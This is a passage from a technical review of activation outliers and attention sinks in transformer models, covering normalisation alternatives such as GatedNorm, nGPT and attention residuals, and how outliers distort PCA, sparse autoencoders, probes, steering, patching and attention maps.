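In the smaller model, by contrast, DynamicTanh had to train at about an eighth of the baseline's learning rate. A low learning rate can raise the loss whatever the normalisation. When Sun and colleagues cut their baseline's rate to a quarter, its loss rose by about 0.16. Qiu and colleagues do not report an RMSNorm model trained at 0.0005, so their 0.252 combines the effect of DynamicTanh with that of the lower learning rate. The version of DynamicTanh may matter as well, but Sun and colleagues specify neither the version nor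 its starting values.

The measurements are therefore compatible. DynamicTanh does little harm at a low learning rate, but considerable harm when it prevents a model from training at a higher one. Only Sun and colleagues tested sandwich normalisation, so there are no conflicting results to reconcile. Sandwich normalisation keeps RMSNorm in front of each block, so the largest entry in that model, 520, could still cause RMSNorm to scale down the others.

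Sun and colleagues conclude that the overlap between massive activations and sinks is incidental and that a model can lose either without measurable harm, but Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference talk, calls outliers essential for rescaling. The DynamicTanh runs only weakly support the claim that outliers are essential. For small inputs, $\tanh(\alpha x)$ is close to $\alpha x$, so halving a vector roughly halves the output. A model with DynamicTanh can therefore weaken a token's input directly, without an outlier. It does lose the automatic reduction of vectors that have grown too long, so its instability is better evidence that normalisation is useful than that outliers are.

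Gates recovered most of the lost performance. With gated attention, DynamicTanh could train at a learning rate of 0.002, and its gap to the matching baseline shrank to 0.084. Adding a second gate after DynamicTanh reduced the gap to 0.018.

### PreAffine and GatedNorm

If a model uses outliers for rescaling, it should give them up when it has another way to rescale. Qiu and colleagues tested two. The first, PreAffine, multiplies each dimension by a learned number before RMSNorm:

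$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

The stream no longer has to hold a very large value, because $\lambda$ can enlarge an ordinary one as it enters the normalisation. This moves the outlier into a parameter, much as a learned sink term does with the attention sink. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, one entry of $\lambda$ reached 7.19, at dimension 1326, so an activation of 10 there counts as about 72 in the root-mean-square. The ordinary RMSNorm weight for that dimension was 0.06, which shrinks the value again afterwards. The largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single dimension stood out across tokens any more.

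GatedNorm removes the need for an outlier anywhere in the calculation. It computes a factor between 0 and 1 for each dimension of the normalised vector $y$:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\text{SiLU}(W_1 y)\big)\odot y$$

The matrix $W_1$ reduces the vector to 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands them again, so the gate has few parameters. In the 2-billion-parameter model it adds 3.7 million, or about 0.2 per cent, although the paper gives the figure as 2 per cent. With GatedNorm, the RMSNorm weight furthest from 1 in the larger model was 0.73, so the model no longer suppressed a particular dimension after normalisation.

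The table below compares the two methods. All the models also have gated attention. The scores are averages over eleven tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability, for the 24.6-billion-parameter model after training on 500 billion tokens. The 4-bit scores are for models with both weights and activations in 4 bits.

| Method | Largest activation, 2B | Loss, 2B | Score, 24.6B | 4-bit score, 24.6B |
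|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 2,800 | 1.957 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| With PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| With GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

GatedNorm gives the best result in every column. More than a third of its two-point gain at full precision comes from one test, MATH, where the score rose from 53.9 to 62.7. A smaller model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens improved by 1.4 points with GatedNorm, with no comparable jump on any one test.

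Outliers less clearly explain the 4-bit results. GatedNorm leads by 2.5 points, but it already led by 2.1 before quantization. PreAffine halved the largest value in the residual stream but still lost more from quantization than the model without it, 3.2 points compared with 1.8. Four-bit arithmetic rounds the inputs to each matrix, which come after normalisation, so the largest value in the stream is a poor predictor of how many points quantization loses. SmoothQuant, a standard method that shifts large values from activations into weights, raised all three 4-bit scores by less than half a point and did not change their order.

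The most direct test of the rescaling argument is a variant of GatedNorm that computes one factor for the whole vector instead of one per dimension. An outlier can adjust the other entries only in this way, by scaling them all by the same factor. The variant reduced outlier dimensions about as well as the full version, but its loss stayed close to the baseline's. This supports the idea that outliers act as a common scaling factor, and suggests that the full version's lower loss comes from finer control over individual dimensions rather than from removing outliers.

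The gate makes the 2-billion-parameter model about 5 per cent slower. In timings of eight-layer models, the overhead fell from 8.1 per cent with 2,048 dimensions to 3.6 per cent with 8,192, and it was under 3 per cent in the mixture-of-experts models. Replacing the sigmoid with other activation functions made the outliers unstable during training or, when the gate used a single factor per vector, caused training to diverge.

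### Removing normalisation altogether

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* removes the normalisation layers and replaces each of their functions separately. Its Outlier Protected block keeps signals at a workable size across layers and adds a mechanism to prevent entropy collapse, in which attention concentrates on too few tokens and training becomes unstable. Training was unstable when the researchers left this mechanism out.

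The kurtosis of the residual stream was up to four orders of magnitude lower than in a pre-norm model, with the largest differences in early layers. On nearly 4.5 billion tokens of text from books, models with up to 1.2 billion parameters learned as fast as pre-norm models. This is further evidence against the view that removing outliers harms a model. DynamicTanh does little beyond removing normalisation, whereas this block also replaces its stabilising effect. Training was short, though, at less than a twentieth of what Qiu and colleagues used, and the paper does not explain why normalisation produces outliers, for which the rescaling argument is one possible explanation.

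### A penalty instead of a cap

*TWEO* penalizes extreme activations instead of clipping them. Large values still pass forward unchanged, but the gradient pushes the weights towards producing smaller ones, so the model can adjust gradually without losing part of its signal at a cap.

The main benefit is faster training. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training in 8-bit floating-point numbers collapsed, but 8-bit training with the penalty matched a 16-bit baseline and processed 36 per cent more data in the same time. The trained models also tolerate a simple kind of 8-bit quantization that uses one fixed range for each set of activations. Outliers usually make this method unusable. The comparison changes both the number format and the loss term, so it doesn't show how much the penalty alone affects performance, but the two changes together evidently do little harm.

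The paper attributes outliers to weight vectors that point in nearly the same direction, and calls the outliers a mechanical artefact that doesn't depend on the data. Sun and colleagues likewise found aligned rows in the blocks that write massive activations. But this mechanism can still serve a purpose, so the finding does not refute the rescaling argument. Keeping activations under 20 doesn't rule out rescaling either, since an entry near 20 can still dominate a vector whose other entries are small.

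### Activations on a sphere

A stricter approach fixes the length of every vector. *nGPT* (2024) normalises the embeddings, the residual stream and the vectors that make up the weight matrices to length 1, so that they all lie on the surface of a sphere with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. Each block proposes a new point on the sphere, and the model moves part of the way towards it. If $b$ is the block's normalised output, the update has the form

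$$h \leftarrow \text{Norm}\big(h + \alpha \odot (b - h)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ holds a learned step size for each dimension. Values cannot accumulate over depth as they do in a pre-norm model, because the model rescales the vector after every step. No entry can exceed 1.

Keeping vectors on the sphere does not by itself prevent outliers, because it fixes their length but not their direction. If all 4,096 entries of a unit vector are equal, each is about 0.016, but a unit vector can also have one entry of 0.99, which makes it as lopsided as a spike token in Llama. The separate step size for each dimension also keeps the coordinate axes special, and the optimiser experiments suggest that learned scales of this kind can help align outliers with the axes.

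According to the 2024 paper, nGPT needs 4 to 20 times fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. The saving in time is proportionately smaller because each step includes extra normalisation of activations and weights. The design also needs its own training recipe. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to mixture-of-experts models that combine attention with Mamba-2, a type of layer that carries information along the text in a fixed-size state. The paper's recipe includes a modified AdamW, a different learning-rate schedule and a control on how far each update turns the weight vectors.

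### Attention across layers

Attention residuals, which Moonshot AI's Kimi team introduced in 2026, replace the running sum over depth with a weighted average of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. The weights come from a softmax, so they sum to one and the average cannot exceed its largest component. This should make the growth that pre-norm allows much weaker. The small-model comparison of Block Attention Residuals described earlier found such a reduction, but *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite.

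They added attention residuals to pretrained models and continued training for 500 steps. As a control, they gave the unmodified models the same extra training. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Version | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, same extra training | 3.07 | 5.2 | 9.05 | 9.85 |
| Attention residuals | 91.7 | 84.4 | 8.98 | 30.2 |
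| Softmax-plus-one over tokens | 3.08 | 13.8 | 9.07 | 10.4 |
| Softmax-plus-one over tokens and layers | 3.03 | 12.5 | 9.00 | 9.36 |
| OASIS | 3.02 | 12.3 | 8.01 | 8.16 |

The last three versions also have attention residuals. Attention residuals hardly changed perplexity without quantization but tripled it after 8-bit quantization. The average attention on the first token rose from 0.11 in the original model to 0.56. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same pattern.

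Luo and colleagues explain this as another case of the no-op problem. The softmax over layers must distribute all its weight even when no earlier layer has anything useful to contribute. Their remedy, OASIS, uses softmax-plus-one over both tokens and layers, and lowers the weight of a layer whose heads mostly attended to nothing. However, their results suggest that the softmax over layers is not sufficient to cause the outliers, because kurtosis returned to about 3 when they used softmax-plus-one over tokens alone and left the softmax over layers unchanged.

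The experiment is better evidence about converting a trained model than about attention residuals as a design. The researchers used an unofficial implementation and trained for only 500 steps, which gives a model little time to adapt to a new way of combining its layers. The baseline figures are also puzzling, because the largest value in Llama 3.2 1B is about 5, whereas Mao and colleagues found massive activations in that model. Luo and colleagues average their measurements over many outputs, which may hide extreme values at a single token.

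OASIS did not fully restore the converted models' performance either. On RULER with texts of up to 12,000 tokens, the original Llama model scored 0.786, the version with attention residuals 0.500 and the version with OASIS 0.721.

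## How outliers distort interpretability tools

Gates, penalties and new kinds of normalisation all require training or converting a model. Researchers who study an existing model can only correct for its outliers in their analysis, and the right correction depends on the tool.

### Principal components and entropy

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers use the share of variance along each direction to judge how many dimensions a representation occupies.

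Suppose that a text has ten tokens, and that the first token's vector has length 1,000 while the other nine have length 10. The first token then accounts for 1,000,000/1,000,900, or 99.9 per cent, of the total squared length. PCA normally subtracts the average vector first, but if all ten vectors are perpendicular, the first component still accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance. That component mainly separates the first token from the rest, and all the differences among the other nine are in the remaining 0.1 per cent.

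Measures of rank and entropy inherit the problem. Put the token vectors in the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure its strength along perpendicular directions. The matrix-based entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

The entropy of the nine ordinary tokens alone is 3.17 bits, the highest possible for nine vectors, but including the first token lowers it to 0.013 bits.

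*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* proves the general result. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the total for all the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the others align with it. Then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}$$

so a large enough $M$ forces one direction to dominate, wherever the other vectors point. The paper measured this on school mathematics problems in six models. Entropy dropped at the layers where the first token's vector became very long, and recovered near the end of the network. In Llama 3 8B, the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's output at the start token. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the attention sinks disappeared.

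The paper concludes that middle layers compress their representations, and that this helps to explain why simple classifiers work best on vectors from between 25 and 75 per cent of the network's depth. But the theorem would hold even if the ordinary tokens were not compressed at all. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first component's share of the variance in a middle layer with and without certain tokens:

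| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no start token in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the apparent compression comes almost entirely from one token. If the same is true of the models in the entropy study, something else must explain why classifiers succeed at that depth.

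Dropping position one doesn't always work, as the other rows show. Full stops and newlines can be spike tokens too, and Oh and colleagues found that the first full stop in Llama 2 7B keeps its massive activations even after a start token is added. In Gemma, the start token probably wasn't always at the first position, because of padding, so removing it by name worked better than removing it by index. Leaving the start token out of the input isn't a good solution either, because it spreads the problem to later tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, and Barbero and colleagues showed that it can break a model trained with a fixed start token.

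Dropping tokens by vector length is safer. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than five times the median. This removed 0.8 per cent of the tokens, about one in each 128-token text, and reduced the first component's share from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. The cutoff needs checking at each layer, because at layer 30 a cutoff of 20 times the median removed nothing, so the share stayed at 75 per cent.

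Studies of the same model can disagree if they include different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with large middle-layer values, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components are enough to reach 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers, while other models need hundreds. It places Llama 3 8B in the second group, with no value above about 40. Since other researchers have found massive activations in that model, the analysis probably left out the start token.

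Choosing a different layer can also avoid the problem. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) used layer 10 of Evo, a model of DNA sequences, partly because the first token's vector became very long at layer 11 and the rank collapsed. If that token alone caused the collapse, excluding it might have made layer 11 usable.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. In the common TopK version, the encoder scores thousands of features and keeps only those with the highest scores, for example the top 64. The reconstruction is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by its score.

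Training minimises the squared error, and researchers usually report the fraction of variance left unexplained. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, this fraction splits into two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the first principal component almost perfectly. If that component holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, the overall relative error understates the relative error on the remaining variance by a factor of about $1/(1-w_1)$. For Qwen2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explain 99.96 per cent of the variance but miss 33 per cent of the variance outside the first component. Anyone with access to the activations can correct this by projecting out that component and recomputing the error.

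Outliers also distort the ranking of features by importance. Researchers typically measure a feature's importance by setting it to zero and seeing how much the language model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same data with different random seeds. In five of ten models, 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

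This happens because TopK limits the number of active features but not the size of their scores. Suppose the first component of a vector is 100. One feature pointing along that component can supply all of it, but so can two features at 45 degrees on either side, each with a score of 70.7, because their sideways parts of 50 and −50 cancel. Removing one of the pair halves the component and leaves an unwanted sideways value of 50. Each run finds a different set of such features, and in four models the sideways part alone accounted for 88 to 100 per cent of the damage from removing them. When Delisle and Tan added a small penalty on the size of the scores in GPT-2, the proportion of the top 50 features that recurred across runs rose from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent.

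For an existing autoencoder, they recommend excluding from the ranking any feature that aligns even slightly with the first component. This removes at most 4 per cent of the features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recur. Their more thorough method, bypass, retrains the autoencoder without the first component and adds that component back afterwards. Bypass also reduced the error on the remaining variance by 34 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B, but by less than 5 per cent in the other models.

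Published collections of autoencoders handle the problem in different ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024) left start, end and padding tokens out of training. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes OpenAI's autoencoders for GPT-2, which rescale every vector to the same length. The last column gives Delisle and Tan's median ratio of the error outside the first component to the total error. A ratio of 1 means the total error is not misleading.

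| Collection | Treatment of outliers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | No special tokens; one fixed scale for all vectors | 1.05 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | No special tokens | 2.1 |
| Llama Scope | No special tokens | 1.02 |
| OpenAI, GPT-2 | Every vector centred and rescaled | 1.03 |
| Qwen Scope | No vectors of extreme length; cutoff unpublished | 98.8 on all tokens, 1.03 without the longest |

The medians hide some variation. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the ratio is 1.56 even without the special tokens.

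An autoencoder that never saw long vectors in training fails badly when it meets them. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders with and without these vectors, then replaced the model's activations at every token with the reconstructions:

| Model | Loss, trained on all tokens | Loss, trained without long vectors | Error on ordinary tokens, trained on all | Error on ordinary tokens, trained without long vectors |
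|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 13.6% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 19.8% | 19.5% |

Filtering barely improved the reconstruction of ordinary tokens and made it worse in Qwen, judging by the errors in the last two columns, which exclude the first component. Researchers can avoid the higher loss by leaving the original vectors in place at spike tokens, but then they can't use the autoencoder to interpret those tokens.

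Keeping the first token in training also has a drawback. The OpenAI researchers found that in GPT-2, the reconstruction of this token's activation has an unusually low relative error, yet substituting it for the original harms predictions more than doing so at other positions. They suggest that later tokens depend on the activation's large component when they attend to the first token. Their autoencoders also regularly learned a feature for the first position, which fires at a nearly constant high value there and weakly at many later tokens. The researchers found no meaning in these weak responses and suspect they are only interference with the direction that marks the first position.

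### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's vectors contain particular information, such as whether a review is positive. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results. A probe can give an outlier dimension a small weight, so outliers should matter less to a probe than to PCA. Delisle and Tan trained probes for four text-classification tasks on features from ordinary autoencoders and from autoencoders with bypass. Average accuracy differed between the two by less than one percentage point in every model.

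The risk is greater when researchers average the vectors of a text before probing. In the example with ten tokens, the first token contributes a vector of length 100 to the average. The other nine, if perpendicular, together contribute one of length 3, so two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity above 0.999. With 20 tokens, the first token's contribution falls to 50. The size of the average therefore depends on the number of tokens, and a sentiment probe could use it if positive reviews tend to be shorter than negative ones. Researchers can prevent this by leaving spike tokens out of the average.

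A steering vector changes a model's behaviour when researchers add it to the residual stream. They usually compute it by recording activations on pairs of contrasting prompts and averaging the differences within each pair. A massive activation with the same value in both prompts cancels out, but a few pairs with very large differences can still dominate the average. If nine pairs differ by 1 in one direction and a tenth differs by 10 in another, the average points more towards the tenth pair's direction than towards that of the other nine.

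*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computed steering vectors by averaging the activation differences between paired prompts, after rescaling each difference to length 1. In Gemma 3 27B, rescaling improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point. For the concept that improved most, a few pairs had differences roughly ten times larger than the rest. The differences varied less in size in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper recommends the ordinary average for those models. The outliers here are pairs of prompts, not dimensions, so the result does not show that outlier dimensions distort steering vectors.

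Massive activations affect which tokens a steering vector works on. Normalisation discards the length of a token's activation vector, so the effect of steering depends on how far it turns that vector. Adding a perpendicular steering vector of length 10 turns an ordinary token's activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but a first token's activation of length 1,000 by only about half a degree.

### Activation patching and ablation

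Activation patching copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures how the prediction changes. If the change is large, researchers conclude that the activation carries the information that differs between the prompts.

If the two prompts in a patching experiment begin with the same token, that token's vector is identical in both runs, because the first token cannot attend to later ones, and patching it has no effect. The effect should also be small when the first tokens differ. Shi and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B that, once massive activations have formed, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for different inputs. Yet setting those massive activations to zero can ruin a model, so patching would rank the first token among the least important and zeroing would rank it among the most important. The rankings would differ because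 patching tests whether the token carries information specific to the prompt, while zeroing tests whether the model depends on the token at all.

Tools that use the model's output matrix to translate intermediate vectors into predicted words also make the first token's importance easy to miss. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that the large vector at the start token lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect the matrix's output. Such a tool would therefore show little at this token, even though many attention heads rely on it.

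Replacing an activation with a value it takes elsewhere, instead of zero, keeps the scale realistic. Delisle and Tan did this for autoencoder features, using values from other tokens where the feature was active. In GPT-2, 83 per cent of the top 50 features then recurred between runs even without bypass. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5 per cent recurred without bypass, compared with 95.5 per cent with it, so changing the replacement value solves only part of the problem.

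Outliers can make a patching experiment fail completely. In a test of grammar, Delisle and Tan chose five features from the top 50 and patched them to make the model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject changed. The model also had to keep its preference when a different noun changed. The table gives the success rate for each way of ranking the features:

| Model | Standard ranking | Aligned features left out | Bypass |
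|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |

In Gemma 2 2B, where the first component is less dominant, the success rate was 64 to 65 per cent whichever ranking was used. In the other models, the standard ranking produced no features that worked. But success rates in GPT-2 and Qwen were still low after correction, so outliers were not the only obstacle.

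### Attention maps

An attention map shows how much weight each token gives to every other token. Researchers often read a high weight as a sign that information flows from one token to the other. Su and colleagues cite a finding that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token receives the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads. On that reading, language models would get most of their information from the start of the text.

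Kobayashi and colleagues proposed the remedy, which is to multiply each attention weight by the length of the token's transformed value vector. Suppose a head gives the start token a weight of 0.92 and two words 0.04 each, and their transformed value vectors have lengths of 0.1, 5 and 5. The start token's share of the total then falls from 92 to 19 per cent.

Deleting the start token from the attention map and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one would be a mistake. Each of the two words would then get a weight of 0.5, the same as in a head that attends only to them, even though that head's output would be 12.5 times as large. The weight on the start token shows how inactive the head is, and rescaling removes that information.

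Weighting by length also has an advantage over ignoring sinks altogether, because some sinks do contribute. Fesser and colleagues found sinks with ordinary value vectors in image models, and *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that combine images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that shapes the output. However, the method ignores direction, so two long contributions that point in opposite directions both look important even though they cancel.

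### A nuisance or an obstacle

Much of the evidence suggests that a few lines of code can correct these distortions, which would make outliers a nuisance for interpretability but not an obstacle. Excluding less than 1 per cent of the tokens makes the variance in GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B look ordinary. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised from 4 to 86 per cent the proportion of important autoencoder features that recur, and removing up to 49 more brought no consistent gain. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component accounts for only 11 per cent of the variance, 96 per cent of the top features recur without any correction.

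Standardising each dimension, the usual way to keep outlier dimensions from dominating cosine similarity, works poorly if the spike tokens are still in the data. For example, if a dimension is 1,000 at the first token and between −1 and 1 at the other nine, its average is about 100 and its standard deviation about 300. After standardising, the nine ordinary values differ by less than 0.01, so any information in those differences has almost no effect on the similarity. Removing the spike tokens before calculating the average and standard deviation avoids this.

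Outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens, need more care because they can contain the answer to the task, as Rudman and colleagues found in fine-tuned GPT-2. That model's most variable dimension had an average variance of about 3,512, compared with 4.9 in BERT. Standardising changes only the dimension's scale, whereas deleting the dimension or projecting out the first component removes its information. A researcher who deleted it would underestimate how much the model's vectors contain about the task.

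Correcting for outliers also leaves some interpretation problems unsolved. With bypass, automatically written descriptions of the top features predicted their activity better in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and three Pythia models, but worse in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Even with the first component removed, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features recur between runs. Outliers explain why the top of the ranking is so unstable, but not why so many ordinary features differ between autoencoders.

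The deflationary view is weakest when researchers want to explain everything a model computes. They can leave out the spike tokens when studying what ordinary tokens represent. But later heads rely on the spike tokens to switch themselves off, so a full explanation of the computation has to include them. Bypass keeps the language model working only because it copies the first component through unchanged, and the autoencoder's features do not explain that component.

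## Whether models trained without outliers are easier to analyse

A few lines of code can correct most of the distortion that outliers cause, so training a model without them needs to make analysis easier in ways beyond saving researchers that step. To test whether it does, researchers need to apply the same tool to two models that differ only in the modification that prevents outliers. They also need a score that does not simply measure the outliers. The first principal component's share of the variance is unsuitable, for example, because it falls when massive activations disappear, even if nothing else in the model has become clearer.

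Other scores have the opposite bias and make autoencoders seem worse on a model without outliers. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B explain 99.96 per cent of the variance, but equally good autoencoders would explain only 67 per cent if the model lacked the first component. The best scores compare a tool's output with a known answer, such as the position of an object that people have marked in an image. A fair test should also include the ordinary model with its outliers corrected, because correcting them takes less computation than retraining.

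### Registers in vision transformers

The best evidence comes from image models. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that about 2.4 per cent of the patches in the largest DINOv2 model are outliers, with vectors roughly ten times as long as the others, and that they occur mostly in uniform areas of background. A linear probe identified an ordinary patch's position 41.7 per cent of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8 per cent. A single outlier patch was enough to identify a type of aircraft 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.1 per cent for an ordinary patch. The model seems to overwrite patches that hold little local information and use them to store information about the whole image.

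Their remedy is to add a few learned tokens, called registers, to the patches at the input and discard the registers at the output. They trained three kinds of model, both without registers and with four of them. With four registers, the long patch vectors disappeared, accuracy barely changed, and computation rose by less than 2 per cent.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, got a similar result without training. In the image model OpenCLIP, they traced the high-norm patches to fewer than ten neurons in one feed-forward block. They added a token filled with zeros to the input. For each of these neurons, they copied its highest activation to the new token and set its activation on every other token to zero.

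Both groups tested their models with LOST, a method that locates objects from the similarities between image patches. The table shows the percentage of images in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection, in which LOST located an object correctly.

| Model | No registers | Trained registers | Register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III, Darcet and colleagues | 11.7 | 27.1 | – |
| OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues | 38.8 | 37.1 | – |
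| DINOv2, Darcet and colleagues | 35.3 | 55.4 | – |
| DINOv2, Jiang and colleagues | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP, Jiang and colleagues | 30.8 | – | 30.9 |

In the DINOv2 models that Jiang and colleagues compared, the one trained with registers scored 56.2, and the one given a register after training scored 53.8. The outliers did obstruct this tool, but moving them in a finished model gave about nine tenths of the improvement from retraining.

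Registers didn't improve OpenCLIP's results with LOST because Darcet and colleagues ran LOST on the model's value vectors. Even without registers, the outliers don't appear there, though they do appear in the queries and keys. Using the value vectors avoided the problem without changing the model.

The evidence on attention maps is weaker. Darcet and colleagues show that maps from models with registers look smoother. Jiang and colleagues scored such maps on 4,276 images by turning them into outlines of the main object and measuring their overlap with outlines drawn by people. Overlap is the area the two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover.

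| Measure | DINOv2 | DINOv2, trained registers | DINOv2, register added afterwards | OpenCLIP | OpenCLIP, register added afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 38.3 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Pixels classified correctly | 87.6 | 91.4 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Average precision | 80.6 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 82.1 |

The model with trained registers did worse than the ordinary one on two of the three measures, so smoother maps are not necessarily more accurate. The two DINOv2 models come from separate training runs, which may explain some of the difference.

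Registers also preserve the function of the outliers. Darcet and colleagues classified aircraft with 73.3 per cent accuracy from a high-norm patch in a model without registers, and with 71.1 per cent accuracy from the register in a model that had one. Ordinary patches held about as much local information in both models. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed the neurons responsible for the outliers without providing a register, OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by about 20 per cent.

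*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest norms in each model as outliers. Every model has outliers by that definition, so only the behaviour of these tokens can show which models have a problem.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

LayerNorm and RMSNorm make it hard to measure how much one component contributed to a prediction, because both divide by a number that depends on the whole vector. Suppose the final vector is (3, 1) and one head contributed (2, 0). RMSNorm turns (3, 1) into about (1.34, 0.45). Without the head, the vector would be (1, 1), which RMSNorm leaves unchanged, so the head's true effect is about (0.34, −0.55). Direct logit attribution, a common shortcut, keeps the original divisor of 2.24 and estimates the effect as (0.89, 0).

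*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) showed that the smallest GPT-2 can work without LayerNorm's division. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the divisor with a fixed average in one layer at a time and fine-tuned the model after each step. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies for just as long with LayerNorm left in place.

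On text like that used for fine-tuning, removal raised the loss relative to the control by 0.067 in the smallest model and by 0.014 to 0.025 in the others. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. On a broader collection of text, the largest model also failed badly on a few sequences, which raised its average loss to 130, compared with 2.5 for the control. Excluding sequences with tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, its loss was 2.40 and the control's was 2.38.

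In the medium-sized model, the length of the first token's vector normally rises from about 500 to 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. A fixed divisor would pass a very long vector on at full length, so training should favour keeping it short. Baroni and colleagues also penalised differences in scale between tokens, but they saw the same change without the penalty. The share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 per cent, which is further evidence that sinks can survive without massive activations.

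The effect on interpretability depends on the tool:

- Direct logit attribution became exact. Its average error was 49 per cent of the true effect in the original small model, 58 per cent in the control and zero without LayerNorm.
- Attribution patching did not improve. This method uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching at a much lower cost. On 480 prompts about which of two people receives an object, its estimates were about as inaccurate as in the control.

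The first result follows from the algebra. Fixing the divisor removes a non-linear step, which makes the shortcut equal to the true effect whether or not the model still has outliers. The second result is a better test of whether the model has become easier to analyse, because the design does not guarantee it. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other non-linear parts of the transformer limit the method.

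Removing LayerNorm did eliminate one mechanism that researchers would otherwise have to explain. GPT-2 has "confidence neurons", which act through the final LayerNorm to adjust how certain its predictions are. These neurons had no effect in the modified medium-sized model. But that model was also overconfident, so it was simpler partly because it had lost a useful function. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 instead of about 0.019. (The paper prints the second figure as 0.0019, which must be a misprint, because its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

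### Weight-sparse transformers and the learned sink term

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct claim about language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest set of connected parts, or circuit, that could do the task with every other part fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

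Some of these models have a learned sink term in the softmax. Gao and colleagues report that it makes attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. However, the sixteenfold reduction comes from sparse weights, so it does not show how much the sink term contributes. One of their clearest circuits, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. It comes from a model without the sink term.

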